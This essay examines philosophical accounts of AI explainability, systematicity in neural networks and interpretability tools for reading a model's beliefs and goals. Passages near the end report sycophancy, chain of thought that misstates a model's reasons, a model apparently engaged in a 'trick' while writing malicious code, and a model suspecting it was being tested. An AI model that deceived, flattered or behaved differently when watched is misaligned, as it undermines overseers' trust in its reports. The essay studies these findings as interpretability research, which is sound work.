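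The two sides would give engineers different instructions. Erasmus and colleagues want any simpler explanation to have a known relation to the one it replaces. For example, if a network has learned to output the absolute value of a number, one simpler explanation is that the output equals the input when the input is positive. This is exactly true for those inputs, while other interpretations are only approximately true. On this view, the lender's engineers should start with the full calculation and be able to show how any simpler explanation relates to it.

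Páez proposes building a simpler substitute, such as a small decision tree that imitates the network, and judging it by what users can do with it. The substitute only has to be "true enough" of the network, a phrase he takes from the philosopher Catherine Elgin. He prefers substitutes that cover the whole model to explanations of single cases, partly because in one experiment people who saw only explanations of single cases predicted a system's advice no better than people who saw no explanation.

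Suppose the tree agrees with the network on 95 of every 100 refusals. It might be good enough for a loan officer who wants a general sense of how the network behaves. But the tree would have approved the other five applicants, so it contains no reason for refusing them, and a lender who based a refusal letter on it would have to invent one. Páez can fairly reply that the context determines how accurate a substitute must be, but then truth matters a great deal again when the lender is writing to an individual.

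### What people want explainability for

Both sides of this dispute assume that making networks understandable is worth the effort. Krishnan is less sure. In *Against Interpretability* (2020), she argues that explainability is often a poor proxy for aims such as avoiding discrimination or justifying decisions, and she would rather researchers pursued those aims directly. If they treat every problem with opaque models as a lack of explainability, they may overlook simpler solutions.

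Suppose the lender wants to know whether the network treats women unfairly. It could take 1,000 men and 1,000 women who were equally reliable borrowers in the past and run their files through the network. If the network refuses 150 of the men and 300 of the women, something is probably wrong, although nobody has explained any individual refusal. Individual explanations might hide the problem, since each woman's refusal letter could cite an ordinary reason, such as a short time in her current job.

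Some evidence from medicine supports Krishnan. Nyrup and Robinson describe a team that built a tool for detecting sepsis and found other ways to earn doctors' trust, such as involving them in its development. The doctors did not much care about interpreting the cause of a patient's sepsis, because it would not change the treatment. They wanted to know what data the model used, how the team had validated it and which decisions it was meant to support. Renftle and colleagues note that people may also trust a model because of its past performance or the reputation of whoever promotes it.

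Erasmus and colleagues answer that defining interpretability is not pointless just because other solutions exist. They are right, and comparing refusal rates also has limits. It can show that the network is unfair without showing which part is responsible, and engineers may need to know that to repair the network rather than replace it. Still, given Krishnan's argument, anyone who wants explainability should say what it would achieve that testing the outputs would not.

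In *The Right to Explanation* (2022), Kate Vredenburgh argues that people have an interest in what she calls informed self-advocacy. They need to know the rules by which institutions judge them, both to plan how to meet those rules and to challenge decisions that misapply them. A lender could pass every statistical test of fairness and still leave an applicant unable to do either. In this case explainability is needed in its own right, not as a stand-in for some other property of the model, because people can hardly contest a decision if they aren't allowed to know the grounds for it.

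Her argument doesn't require the lender to explain everything. An applicant who plans to reapply may only need to know that she would have got the loan with a debt of 10, but she also needs that to still be true when she reapplies. If the lender retrains the network every month, an explanation that was accurate in March may be useless by June. Serving the applicant's interest could therefore require the lender to promise to honour old explanations for a while, which is a matter of business policy rather than network design.

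In *Solving the Black Box Problem*, Carlos Zednik (2021) links methods for explaining AI to the questions that different groups ask. According to Kasirzadeh's *Reasons, Values, Stakeholders* (2021), Zednik distinguishes six groups: developers, examiners, operators, executors, data subjects and decision subjects. An employee who enters files into the loan network would be an operator, a past borrower in its training data would be a data subject, and the refused applicant is a decision subject. Nyrup and Robinson report that, for Zednik, operators need to know what the system does, meaning how it maps inputs to outputs, while decision subjects need to know why its outputs are appropriate.

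Kasirzadeh objects that this scheme leaves out ethicists, policy-makers and social scientists, who also judge explanations, often by social and moral standards. Nyrup and Robinson disagree with Zednik more subtly, starting from what the people discussing the system think each group should be able to do, whereas he starts from what the group wants to know. The results can differ when, for example, an applicant has no wish to contest the refusal of her application, perhaps because it never occurred to her that she could, but a regulator may still insist that she be able to.

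Such differences can affect whether a real system counts as explainable. Researchers in China built a model to predict whether patients with disorders of consciousness would recover, and claimed that it had good interpretability. The model is a weighted sum of only nine inputs, such as the patient's age and measures of activity in known brain areas. Nyrup and Robinson agree that it is highly explainable to neuroscientists who want to compare it with earlier findings. They treat a hospital's decision to adopt the model and a doctor's reasoning about a patient as separate purposes, each with its own requirements.

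Current methods also answer few of the questions that users might ask. Renftle and colleagues list seven that a user called Alice might ask when her spam filter catches an email. She might ask why the filter caught this email, how it distinguishes spam from other email, what distinguishes the two in the training data, or how the filter works. She might also ask whether it works like her old filter, why it disagrees with her about this email, or what really makes an email spam. Renftle and colleagues argue that current algorithms answer only how the filter distinguishes spam from other email, and only by representing the filter as a simple function of attributes that people understand. Even this can be impossible, because a filter may rely on a numerical attribute that no one has a word for.

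Renftle and colleagues exclude the question about this particular email because a full answer would describe how developers created the filter, which most algorithms ignore. That seems too strict. Páez mentions methods that look for the most influential training examples, and these give some information about where a model came from. On a contrastive account, Alice may only want to know what would have got the email through, which one can answer without the filter's history. So which of the seven questions the algorithms can answer, and therefore how many, depends partly on which account of explanation one accepts. Renftle and colleagues' argument about the last question is stronger. A perfect explanation of the loan network would not reveal what makes people repay their debts, because the network could be wrong about that.

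### The right to an explanation in the AI Act

Lenders in the European Union have a legal reason to care about these distinctions. Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of some decisions that an organisation bases on the output of certain high-risk AI systems. The right applies if the decision has legal effects on a person, or affects her in a similarly significant way, and she considers that it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation that used the system (here the lender, not the developer) must then explain clearly and meaningfully what role the system played in the decision-making procedure and what the main elements of the decision were.

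A printout of every weight would hardly be clear or meaningful to the applicant, and the lender probably doesn't need to describe the network's mechanism. The wording best fits an audience-relative account, but courts will have to decide whether it requires the lender to tell her what would have got her the loan.

A 2026 amendment to the Act made it less clear when the right takes effect. The Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) reports that the amendment postponed the main requirements for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, which include assessing creditworthiness, to 2 December 2027. The original date was 2 August 2026, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). But the postponed requirements are in Chapter III and the right is in Article 86, which is in Chapter IX, so the right may not have been postponed with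 them. If it wasn't, it already applies. A lender might argue that it has no practical effect yet, because the rules for classifying systems as high-risk were also postponed.

Some networks may never fall under the AI Act. According to The Legal 500, the Act covers a high-risk system already in use before the new date only if its design changes significantly after that date. In *EU's AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight* (Soares, 2026), Laura Caroli, who helped negotiate the Act, warns that a hiring system marketed before December 2027 could stay outside it indefinitely. The same reasoning would apply to an old network used for loan decisions, which gives lenders a reason to keep one.

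### Who may set the goal

Legislators set a goal for explanations in Article 86 without waiting for philosophers to agree on what explanations are. Philosophers have studied the subject longest, but their expertise in what an explanation must do to serve a given purpose does not give them authority to decide which purposes people ought to serve.

Nyrup and Robinson imagine an AI system that predicts that a patient will not recover from a coma, and relatives who believe in astrology and ask why. If the only purpose is to help the relatives tell a coherent story about the illness, an explanation that cites the position of the stars could count as good. Nyrup and Robinson accept this consequence of their definition, but reply that there are almost always other purposes, such as giving the relatives true information. Someone who objects to the astrological explanation should argue that truth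 matters more here than comfort, which is a moral question that the definition leaves open.

Moral philosophers have practice with such arguments, but so do doctors, judges and patients' groups, and the relatives have more at stake than any of them. Philosophers also disagree with one another, so deferring to them cannot settle how to divide the budget. An engineer who followed Krishnan might spend the year testing the loan network for discrimination, while one who followed Vredenburgh might spend it improving the letters to refused applicants.

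Philosophers can still show that a goal is confused. In 2018 a committee of the House of Lords said it was unacceptable to deploy an AI system with a substantial impact on someone's life unless it could generate a "full and satisfactory explanation" of its decisions. For a large network, an explanation that satisfied the person affected would leave out nearly everything in the full derivation, which would itself satisfy almost no one. Once someone has pointed this out, the committee has to choose between a full explanation and a satisfactory one, or ask for two documents. It does not need to defer to the philosopher on that choice, and a careful engineer might have noticed the problem too.

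### Do rival accounts leave engineers without a goal?

An engineer who asked what to build and received five answers could reasonably complain that this makes her job harder. Páez quotes a well-known survey of explanation methods which found that technical researchers don't agree on what an explanation is either. Some offer a set of rules, others a decision tree and others a typical example. If philosophers were supposed to supply the goal, they seem to have failed.

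Yao replies that there was never a single goal, and distinguishes four kinds of explanation. Diagnostic explanations expose a model's inner mechanisms, explication makes its outputs understandable, expectation-explanations give stable generalisations about its behaviour, and role-explanations justify its use in a social setting. Each has its own standard of success, which depends on what someone wants to change. The engineer who has to repair the loan network needs a diagnosis. An auditor who wants to know how it will treat self-employed applicants needs a generalisation. Someone who doubts that the lender should use a network at all needs an account of the people and procedures around it, which analysing the weights will not provide.

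This answers the complaint well. Car designers also pursue safety, speed and low cost without first agreeing on what makes a car good. But pluralism would be too easy to satisfy if researchers could choose the standard after seeing the results, because almost any method would then succeed at something. Yao's scheme guards against this only if researchers say in advance what their explanation should let people change.

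Yao's four kinds of explanation and Nyrup and Robinson's definition are less helpful when goals compete. A network that loan applicants can follow may be less accurate, and mistakes in predicting who will repay also harm applicants. Neither account specifies how much accuracy is worth giving up for a network that applicants can follow.

The accounts also differ in how much work they leave for the engineer. Lipton's is already close to a specification, because it requires her to compare the applicant with someone the network approved and report the differences that mattered. Craver's defines what a finished explanation would contain, but she has to find the parts herself, and for curve detection alone that meant tracing 50,000 weights. Under Nyrup and Robinson's, she must know who the audience is and what it needs to do before she can begin, and she may then discover that the best solution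 is to train the audience and leave the network as it is.

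## Goals that philosophers have set for technical research

Philosophers have also set narrower goals than a general account of explanation. They specify something a network should be able to do, or something a tool should be able to find inside it. An engineer can work toward such a goal without first deciding what explanation is.

In a 1988 paper, the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn set a well-known target by arguing that neural networks could not account for a basic feature of human thought. Chalmers set a much newer one by proposing a log of an AI system's beliefs and goals.

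### An argument about John and Mary

Anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John. Fodor and Pylyshyn called this systematicity and thought it needed explaining. People do not learn sentences one at a time, as a tourist does from a phrasebook.

Their explanation was that thoughts have parts. If a mind has symbols for John, Mary and loving, and a rule for combining them, then whatever lets it think that John loves Mary also lets it think that Mary loves John. But an engineer can wire a neural network to handle both thoughts or only one of them. *How Psychological Learning Paradigms Shaped and Constrained Artificial Intelligence* (2026) quotes a later paper by Fodor and Brian McLaughlin, which calls the theory behind networks "absolutely indifferent" between these options. So even if some network turned out to be systematic, being a network would not explain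 why.

The property also matters in practice. If the lender wants a network that can read applicants' letters, the network should not understand "I owe my brother 5,000" but fail to understand "My brother owes me 5,000".

Fodor and Pylyshyn wanted to show that networks were poor models of the mind, not to give engineers a task. According to *Behavioural vs. Representational Systematicity in End-to-End Models* (2025), they did not explicitly present their argument as a challenge, and Fodor and McLaughlin called it one in 1990. Meeting the challenge became a goal because other researchers treated it as one.

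The argument also raises a problem for its supporters, who think the mind works with symbols. Kenneth Aizawa, another philosopher, argued that thoughts can have parts without being systematic. For example, a program could have symbols for John, Mary and loving, but a rule that always puts John first, so it could represent John loving Mary but not Mary loving John. Supporters therefore still have to explain why the mind has the rules it does.

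### An architecture that keeps track of roles

Paul Smolensky, a cognitive scientist, gave the best-known early answer. Suppose a network represents John as (1, 2) and Mary as (3, 1), and represents a sentence by adding up the people in it. "John loves Mary" and "Mary loves John" then both come out as (4, 3), so the result doesn't show who loves whom.

In Smolensky's solution, which he called a tensor-product representation, each role has a list of numbers too. Let the lover be (1, 1) and the loved one be (1, −1). To bind a person to a role, the network multiplies each number in the person's list by each number in the role's list. John as lover is then (1, 1, 2, 2) and Mary as loved one is (3, −3, 1, −1). Adding these gives

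John loves Mary = (4, −2, 3, 1)

With the roles swapped, Mary as lover is (3, 3, 1, 1) and John as loved one is (1, −1, 2, −2), so

Mary loves John = (4, 2, 3, −1)

The network can also recover the people. To find the lover, it adds the first two numbers and halves the result, then does the same with the last two. This gives (4 − 2)/2 = 1 and (3 + 1)/2 = 2 for the first sentence, which represent John, and 3 and 1 for the second, which represent Mary. To find the person loved, it subtracts instead of adding.

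The recovery is exact because the two role lists are at right angles, meaning that multiplying them number by number and adding the products gives zero. With other role lists, recovering one person can return a mixture of both. The list for a sentence also gets long. If each person took 100 numbers and each role 20, every sentence would take 2,000.

Anyone who knows the role lists can read off who loves whom from such a network, so the design makes the network systematic and also a little easier to explain. Smolensky presented the design as a reply to Fodor and Pylyshyn, but it did not come from their argument, which contains nothing that suggests multiplying lists of numbers. He had already described the method in a 1987 technical report, and computer scientists needed a way to attach values to variables inside a network regardless of the argument.

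Fodor and McLaughlin published a reply subtitled "Why Smolensky's solution doesn't work", which *Quantifying artificial intelligence through algorithmic generalization* (2024) still cites. They argued that John's list cannot cause anything, because it is not present in (4, −2, 3, 1) in the way that the word "John" is present in the sentence. This is unlikely to worry an engineer, because the next layer can recover John's list with simple arithmetic. They also repeated the original point that someone could have built a network without these representations. That is true, but it means that no example of a systematic network could answer their objection.

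### Training a network to be systematic

Lake and Baroni (2023), in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, claimed to have met the challenge differently. They kept a standard architecture and changed the training, without designing any representations by hand.

They first tested people, since earlier writers had mostly relied on thought experiments about what people can do. Twenty-five participants learned a small invented language whose words stand for coloured circles or for ways of arranging them. "Dax" means a red circle, "wif" a green one and "lug" a blue one. "Wif blicket dax" means green, red, green. "Kiki" swaps what comes before and after it, so "dax kiki lug" means blue, red. Longer instructions combine these words, so "wif blicket dax kiki lug" means blue, green, red, green. After studying 14 examples, participants were given ten new instructions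 and got 80.7% of them exactly right.

The network was a transformer, the architecture behind current language models, with about 1.4 million weights. Lake and Baroni trained it on 100,000 puzzles of this kind, each with its own randomly generated rules. A word that meant red in one puzzle might mean "repeat three times" in the next, so the network had to learn to work out meanings from the examples instead of memorising them. They then froze the weights and tested it on the language that the people had learned, whose rules they had kept out of training. Its answers were right 82.4% of the time on average. The best of ten training runs got everything right when the network always gave its most probable answer.

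The closeness of 82.4% to 80.7% is less impressive than it looks, because Lake and Baroni wanted to imitate people's mistakes too and added wrong answers to the training data, of the same kinds and at about the same rate as people's. For two standard tests, the network trained only on correct answers, so those results are better evidence. In one test, a network sees the command "jump" only on its own and must then carry out commands such as "jump around right twice". An ordinary transformer got 99.27% of these wrong, and theirs got 0.22% wrong.

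Lake and Baroni's network still got every answer wrong when the correct output was longer than any in training, and on three kinds of new sentence structure. The researchers say that these failures mostly concern a different ability, which Fodor and Pylyshyn called productivity. They also concede that their method will not let a standard network handle puzzles that differ in kind from those it practised on.

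Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026) argue for this second point in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands*. They found that the network struggles to learn rules even slightly different from those in its training, and concluded that nobody has met the challenge. They tested only one small network, so their result does not show how well far larger language models would do.

This dispute is also about where the network's systematicity comes from. Fodor and Pylyshyn wanted an architecture that would make systematicity inevitable, whereas Lake and Baroni say that their network's systematicity comes from its training data, not its architecture. The ordinary transformer that got 99.27% wrong had the same architecture as the one that got 0.22% wrong, which is roughly what Fodor and McLaughlin meant by indifference. So Lake and Baroni found a way to produce systematic behaviour, within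 limits, but they come close to agreeing with their opponents on the original question.

*Behavioural vs. Representational Systematicity in End-to-End Models* warns that researchers often confuse systematic behaviour with systematic representations. A network might answer questions about both sentences correctly without the reusable part for John that Smolensky's design has. Lake and Baroni tested behaviour, as did *The dynamic interplay between in-context and in-weight learning*. The latter used similar training and found that its network could handle combinations of colours and animals that were missing from the network's examples. To explain how either network reached its answers, someone would still have to study its weights.

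### What the challenge led to

The challenge led to tests. *Probing Linguistic Systematicity* (2020) starts from the kind of example Fodor and Pylyshyn used, and uses an artificial language to check whether networks let a word contribute the same meaning wherever it appears. Lake and Baroni present their whole study as a reply to the 1988 paper. The debate also made the tests more exact. In 1994 Robert Hadley distinguished three levels of systematicity. At the weakest level, a network can understand new sentences if it has already seen each word in the same position. At the strongest, it can also understand words in positions where it has never seen them, so a network that had seen Mary only as the person loved would have to understand a sentence in which she loves someone.

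In other respects, the challenge only described what engineers would have found out anyway. If a company's robot can jump but cannot jump twice, customers will soon complain. The successful architecture did not come from the debate either. Engineers developed the transformer for translating between languages, and Lake and Baroni credit features of it that Fodor and Pylyshyn had not imagined, such as its ability to take inputs of any length. Tensor-product representations, the design offered in reply to the challenge, are not a standard part of today's language models.

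This fits the indirect version of the limit claim fairly well. A philosopher and a cognitive scientist described an ability that networks seemed to lack, other people designed tests for it, and engineers found a training method that enables networks to pass some of those tests.

The philosopher Matthieu Queloz connects this debate to explainability in *Explainability through systematicity* (2025). He argues that explainability is one part of a broader ideal of systematic thought, which is consistent, coherent, comprehensive and based on few principles. This ideal requires much more than the ability to recombine words. The lender's network might interpret every sentence in every application correctly and still refuse one applicant for having changed jobs a year ago while approving an otherwise identical applicant who changed jobs last month. The lender could explain each decision truthfully,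 but nobody could defend the two explanations together as a policy.

Queloz does not think that every system must fully meet this ideal, because how systematic a system should be depends on why we want it to be systematic. A lender would presumably face stricter demands than a company that recommends films. *Neural Computers* (2026), a technical paper, cites Queloz, so the argument has at least reached some engineers. The ideal would be hard to aim at directly. Engineers can test for consistency by comparing decisions about similar applicants, but it is much less clear how they would count a network's principles.

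### From concepts to beliefs and goals

Smolensky's lists record who loves whom, but not whether the network believes that John loves Mary, wants it to be true or is supposing it for the sake of argument. Philosophers call believing, wanting and supposing propositional attitudes, which are ways of relating to something that can be true or false (a proposition). Fearing that it will rain today and giving rain a one in four chance are also propositional attitudes.

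People use such attitudes to explain and predict one another's actions, and in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* Chalmers argues that we will need them to understand AI systems too. A list of the concepts active in a system is not enough, because if "kill" and "humans" are both active, the system may be representing the instruction to kill humans or the instruction not to. This is the same problem as with (4, 3), where the network had the right people but lost the relation between them.

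Knowing the whole proposition that a system represents is not enough to identify the system's attitude toward it. Chalmers points out that a system may believe that lenders often refuse members of some group, or may have the goal of refusing them. A regulator who found the proposition in the loan network would need to know which attitude the network had.

He therefore proposes that researchers build a thought logging system. It would produce a running list of an AI system's attitudes from a full description of the system's calculations and perhaps facts about its surroundings. For a chess program, the log might record the goal of winning, then a judgment, with a probability of 0.8, that moving the queen to f8 will win, then the goal of making that move, and finally the move.

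No log could be complete, because a system that believes one claim arguably also believes that either that claim or some other claim is true, and the other claim could be any of infinitely many. Chalmers suggests logging only the attitudes that are active at the time, the most significant ones, or those that match a search. He would also like the log to include the system's reasons for each attitude and the mechanism behind it. The reasons would matter most to a refused applicant, since she could learn from them which judgments about her led to the refusal.

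The project has a precedent in philosophy. In 1974 David Lewis imagined knowing every physical fact about a man called Karl and asked how one could use those facts to work out what Karl believes, wants and means. Chalmers thinks the task is more realistic for AI, because engineers have nearly complete information about a network, which nobody has about a person.

### How existing methods measure up

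Chalmers compares four methods with this goal.

In causal tracing, researchers give a language model an unfinished sentence such as "The Eiffel Tower is in". They scramble the activity that carries the words "The Eiffel Tower", so that the model no longer answers "Paris", and then restore the original activity piece by piece to see which pieces bring "Paris" back. They can also retrain the relevant layer so that the model answers "Rome" and advises people who want to see the tower to fly there. Although this looks very much like changing a belief, the change seems to depend on the wording, because the altered model does not complete "Rome has a tower called" with "the Eiffel Tower". Causal tracing also deals with only one fact at a time, chosen in advance, and so far it applies only to beliefs.

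A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read information from a network's internal activity. One team trained a network to play the board game Othello and then trained probes to predict what was on each square. A probe might succeed by picking up a correlation that the network never uses. To rule this out, the researchers changed the activity so that it indicated a white tile on a square instead of a black one, and the network began to choose moves that fit a board with a white tile there.

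Another team combined probes for names, countries and which name goes with which country to read out, for example, that Greg lives in Italy. The network had evidently developed its own way of binding things together, whereas Smolensky had designed his. However, training a probe requires examples for which researchers already know the right answer. These are easy to get for a board game but much harder to get for most of what a language model might believe, and it is not obvious how to get them for goals at all.

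Sparse autoencoders find their features without anyone choosing the concepts in advance. The largest one that Anthropic applied to its model Claude 3 Sonnet had 34 million units, with only about 100 active at any moment. One unit responded to the Golden Gate Bridge, and when researchers increased its activation, Claude kept talking about the bridge. A running list of active units would be a start on a log. However, just under half of the units seemed interpretable, and Claude itself interpreted them. The log would also mainly record concepts, since no autoencoder could have a unit for every proposition.

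One unit is active when the model is being sycophantic. Chalmers observes that it is possible to be sycophantic without thinking about sycophancy, or even having the concept. The unit may therefore indicate how the model is behaving instead of what it is thinking about, a distinction that an engineer who read only the label would miss.

The last method relies on chain of thought, the reasoning that many language models write out before they answer. This text often misstates the reasons for a model's answer and leaves a lot out, though it can look like a finished log because it is written in sentences and sometimes mentions goals and probabilities. There is even less reason to expect such text to match the internal process of a system that does not use written reasoning to reach its answers.

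### Reading a model's unspoken words

In July 2026 Wes Gurnee and colleagues published *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which describes a new way to read a model's internal activity. They call it the Jacobian lens. Roughly, it measures how a small change in the activity at one layer affects the words that the model is likely to produce, immediately or later on, and averages this effect over a thousand texts. Leaving out some rescaling, the calculation is

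word scores = W × J × h

Here h is the activity at the layer, J is the average effect of small changes in h on the final layer, and W is the model's usual step from its final layer to words. The highest-scoring words are those that the activity generally disposes the model to say, even if it doesn't say them this time.

When the researchers gave one of Anthropic's models the sum (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the lens picked out 21, then 42, then 49 at successive layers, although the model only has to output the last. To check that the model was using these numbers, the researchers replaced them with others. Replacing 21 with 63 made the model much more likely to answer 133, which is 63 × 2 + 7. Replacing 42 with 63 made it much more likely to answer 70, which is 63 + 7. So the model continued the calculation from the substituted number.

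This comes close to a log of intermediate results, and nobody had to train a separate probe for each number. But Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that the lens produces only a "bag of concepts". A list containing "spider", "legs" and "eight" does not show how the model relates them. The researchers suspect that the model organises its concepts in ways that the lens cannot detect, and leave finding this structure to future work.

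The lens does not reliably identify attitudes either. When a model read search results that the researchers had fabricated, the lens produced words such as "fake" and "fraud". When applied to another model that was prone to writing malicious code, it produced "secretly" and "trick". The first model apparently suspected someone else of deception, while the second was apparently engaged in it. The researchers could tell the difference because they had set up both situations, but someone who had only the word "trick" could not tell whether the model was planning a trick or had spotted one.

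Some other recent tools produce sentences instead of single words. One of them, a natural-language autoencoder, learns to describe a piece of activity in words and to reconstruct the activity from those words. Such descriptions can express relations, so they are closer to what Chalmers wants. But they take more computation to produce, and Gurnee and colleagues warn that they may include details that are not in the activity.

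Gurnee and colleagues compared the autoencoder with their own tool, a lens, by having an AI investigator use each to check claims about what a model was thinking in six cases. The lens did about as well as the autoencoder in four cases. It did worst, scoring 4.5 against the autoencoder's 10.0, in a case where one claim was that the model suspected it was being tested. The lens had produced "reward", "contestant" and "rejection", and the investigator called its evidence "suggestive but far from conclusive". A suspicion that one is being tested is a propositional attitude, which is hard to express in three nouns. However, the comparison favored the autoencoder, because the researchers had used its results to decide which claims were true.

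### Where the work came from

Little evidence suggests that Chalmers's goal prompted this research. In their review of related work, Gurnee and colleagues trace the lens to earlier tools for reading words from a network's layers, and they do not discuss thought logging or propositional interpretability. They noticed independently that concepts without structure are not enough.

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* drew its inspiration mostly from neuroscience. Anthropic invited Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues (2026) to comment on the paper, and wrote in its introduction to their commentary that the global neuronal workspace model "inspired much of our work". According to this theory, the brain has many specialised processors that work unconsciously, and people become conscious of information when it enters a shared workspace that all the processors can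 use.

Philosophy did contribute a concept to the work of Gurnee and colleagues, who set out to find the counterpart of what the philosopher Ned Block called access consciousness, meaning that information is available for reasoning and for controlling speech and action. Block distinguished this from subjective experience in the 1990s. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) attributes the idea of conscious access to both neuroscientists and philosophers. The distinction allowed the researchers to test for several specific abilities without deciding whether a language model feels anything. Block's work therefore probably helped this project more than a recent goal written specifically for interpretability research.

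Chalmers says researchers were already pursuing propositional interpretability under other names, mostly for belief and knowledge, and that he wants to clarify the programme and set challenges for it. It is too early to conclude that the goal has had no effect, because his draft and Gurnee and colleagues' paper are only about a year and a half apart, and he expects thought logging to take decades.

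### What makes a goal useful

A goal is useful partly because of what it rules out. The behavioural version of the systematicity challenge ruled out the ordinary transformer that could follow the command "jump" but not "jump twice". Chalmers's goal rules out lists of active concepts, however long. This may be its greatest benefit, because such lists are easy to mistake for thoughts.

A goal should also not be something that researchers have already achieved trivially. Chalmers avoids arguments about whether AI systems have minds by counting "generalized" attitudes, which even a thermostat has when it represents the temperature as 60 degrees and aims for 70. By that standard, a display showing those two numbers is a complete thought log for the thermostat, and such displays already exist. Similarly, a program that always logged "Goal: answer the user's question" would usually be right about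 a chatbot but uninformative. To avoid this, researchers need to specify which system they mean and concentrate on attitudes that nobody could guess from its outputs.

A goal is also more useful if people can recognise partial progress towards it. Lake and Baroni could report near-perfect results with new words and total failure with longer outputs, so researchers knew what remained to be done. Fodor and Pylyshyn's original demand is less useful in this respect, because an architecture either makes systematicity inevitable or does not. Engineers made progress largely by replacing the philosophers' question with one that they could score.

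Researchers can see some kinds of progress towards a thought log by checking whether a tool reports whole propositions, covers goals as well as beliefs, and works without someone choosing the contents in advance. Accuracy is much harder to judge, because nobody has an independent record of what a model believes. If one tool reports that a model suspects it is being tested and another reports that it does not, researchers can tell which is right only if the two reports predict different behaviour.

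The neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache made a more precise request in their comments on the Jacobian lens. In the brain, information enters the workspace suddenly once a stimulus is strong enough. They proposed showing a model an image at different levels of contrast and checking whether its workspace also switches on suddenly while earlier layers respond gradually. A gradual response in both places would have counted against the comparison with the brain. They sent Anthropic their comments in May and June 2026, while the paper was still changing, partly in response to their queries. In later analyses, which used ambiguous evidence instead of faint images, the early layers represented the ambiguity while later ones quickly settled on one interpretation. Unlike Dehaene and Naccache, Chalmers has not specified what to measure or what result would count as failure for the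 thought log, so whoever builds one will also have to work out how to test it.

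## Turning a definition of explanation into a test

Most definitions of explanation also don't specify how to test whether something meets them. Suppose the lender accepts Nyrup and Robinson's definition, under which a good refusal letter gives applicants the information they need for their purposes. If two firms offer software that writes refusal letters, the lender can't use the definition alone to decide which to buy.

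To compare them, the lender needs a task, such as asking applicants who have read their letters what would have got them the loan. It needs a measure, such as the share who answer correctly, and a baseline, because 60% correct is impressive only if people without a letter do much worse. It also needs evidence that the score measures what the definition describes, because applicants might be able to repeat a sentence from the letter but not use it when they reapply.

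Psychologists call this last problem construct validity. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) raise it for explanations of neural networks in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*. They point out that researchers who agree on the data and the statistics may still disagree about what the results show because they hold different theories.

### A convincing letter about the wrong fact

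It is easiest to measure whether people like an explanation. Suppose the loan network refuses many people mainly because of their postcode. One firm's letters give a short time in the current job as the reason, and the other's give the postcode. Applicants find the first kind sensible and rate it 4.4 out of 5, but they find the second baffling and rate it 2.1. Engineers then take 100 refused files and change one fact at a time. A longer time in the job reverses 3 of the refusals and a different postcode reverses 71, so a lender that went by the ratings would buy the software that gives the wrong reason.

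The numbers are invented, but people are poor judges of their own understanding. Speith, Crook and colleagues (2024), in *Conceptualizing understanding in explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)*, cite a 2002 experiment in which people who had to explain everyday objects with diagrams were systematically overconfident. They also warn that whoever provides an explanation may have an interest in misleading its audience. For example, a lender that doesn't want to disclose its use of postcodes has a reason to prefer the letters about jobs.

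Schuster and Boge (2025), both philosophers, therefore hold that an explanation is trustworthy only if it reflects the processes behind the prediction. This requirement, called faithfulness, needs its own measure.

### Matching the network step by step

Ayonrinde and Jaburi propose a definition of faithful explanation that can be tested against a model's internal activity. They think that a network that has learned something general already contains an explanation of its behaviour, in the steps by which it gets from input to output, and that researchers should try to extract it. For each input in a range D, an explanation E of a model M implies some activity sᵢ at layer i, while M actually has activity xᵢ there. E is explanatorily faithful to M over D to the extent that sᵢ is close to xᵢ at every layer. Behavioural faithfulness is weaker, because it only requires E and M to produce the same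 outputs.

A tiny network shows the difference. Suppose the lender uses one to look for misstated incomes. Its inputs are the income that an applicant states and the income that her employer reports, and it has two units in the middle:

overstatement unit = stated − reported, or 0 if that is negative

understatement unit = reported − stated, or 0 if that is negative

output = the sum of the two units

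If she states 40 and her employer reports 37, the units hold 3 and 0, and the output is 3. One engineer says the network measures overstatement and understatement separately and adds them. Another says it finds the larger figure and subtracts the smaller. Both explanations give the right output for every possible pair of incomes, so both are faithful to the network's behaviour. But the second explanation implies intermediate values of 40 and 37, while the network's are 3 and 0, so only the first is explanatorily faithful.

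This matters if the lender decides to stop flagging people who understate their income. An engineer with the faithful explanation can switch off the understatement unit, so that an applicant who states 37 when her employer reports 40 gets 0 instead of 3. The subtraction explanation doesn't show where to make that change.

The definition still leaves the tester to decide what counts as a match between the explanation's values and the network's. If the faithful engineer had written the amounts out in full, his values would have been 3,000 and 0, but that wouldn't make his explanation false. So the tester has to allow some translation between the two sets of values. No translation can make the subtraction story match, because it gives 40 and 37 whichever figure the applicant stated, while the network's units hold 3 and 0 in one case and 0 and 3 in the other. But if the translation can be as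 complicated as one likes, even an "explanation" that merely repeats the two incomes would match, because the translation would carry out the subtractions. Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept that the required precision, and even the way of measuring it, depends on what people want the explanation for. Some researchers use a stricter check, the interchange intervention, in which they copy activity from one run of the network into another and see whether the output changes as the explanation predicts.

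Faithfulness can't be the only measure, because a printout of every weight would score perfectly. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also want explanations to compress what the network does in a way that helps people understand it, which is much harder to score.

They use these ideas to define mechanistic interpretability as the search for explanations that meet four conditions. The explanation must be model-level, meaning it concerns only the network, not the prompts, tools and other programs around it. It must be ontic, meaning it refers to things that really exist in the network. The subtraction story fails this condition because no unit holds "the larger figure". It must be causal-mechanistic, going from input to output without gaps, so reporting that the network flags self-employed people more often would not be enough. It must also be falsifiable. The faithful engineer risked being proved wrong when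 he switched off the understatement unit, because the network might have kept flagging the same people.

These conditions are pass-or-fail requirements rather than a score. They also exclude some information that a refused applicant might need. If a separate rule overrides the network for applicants under 21, a flawless explanation of the network would not explain why a 20-year-old was turned down. Ayonrinde and Jaburi acknowledge this limit.

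The ontic condition can also be disputed. *Constructive Empiricism for Explainable AI*, by Müller, Toborek and colleagues, starts from the philosopher Bas van Fraassen's view that accepting a scientific theory only means believing it is right about what people can observe. By that standard, an outsider who sees only the income checker's outputs has no reason to prefer either engineer's explanation. The lender does have a reason, because it can observe every unit.

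### What a person can do with an explanation

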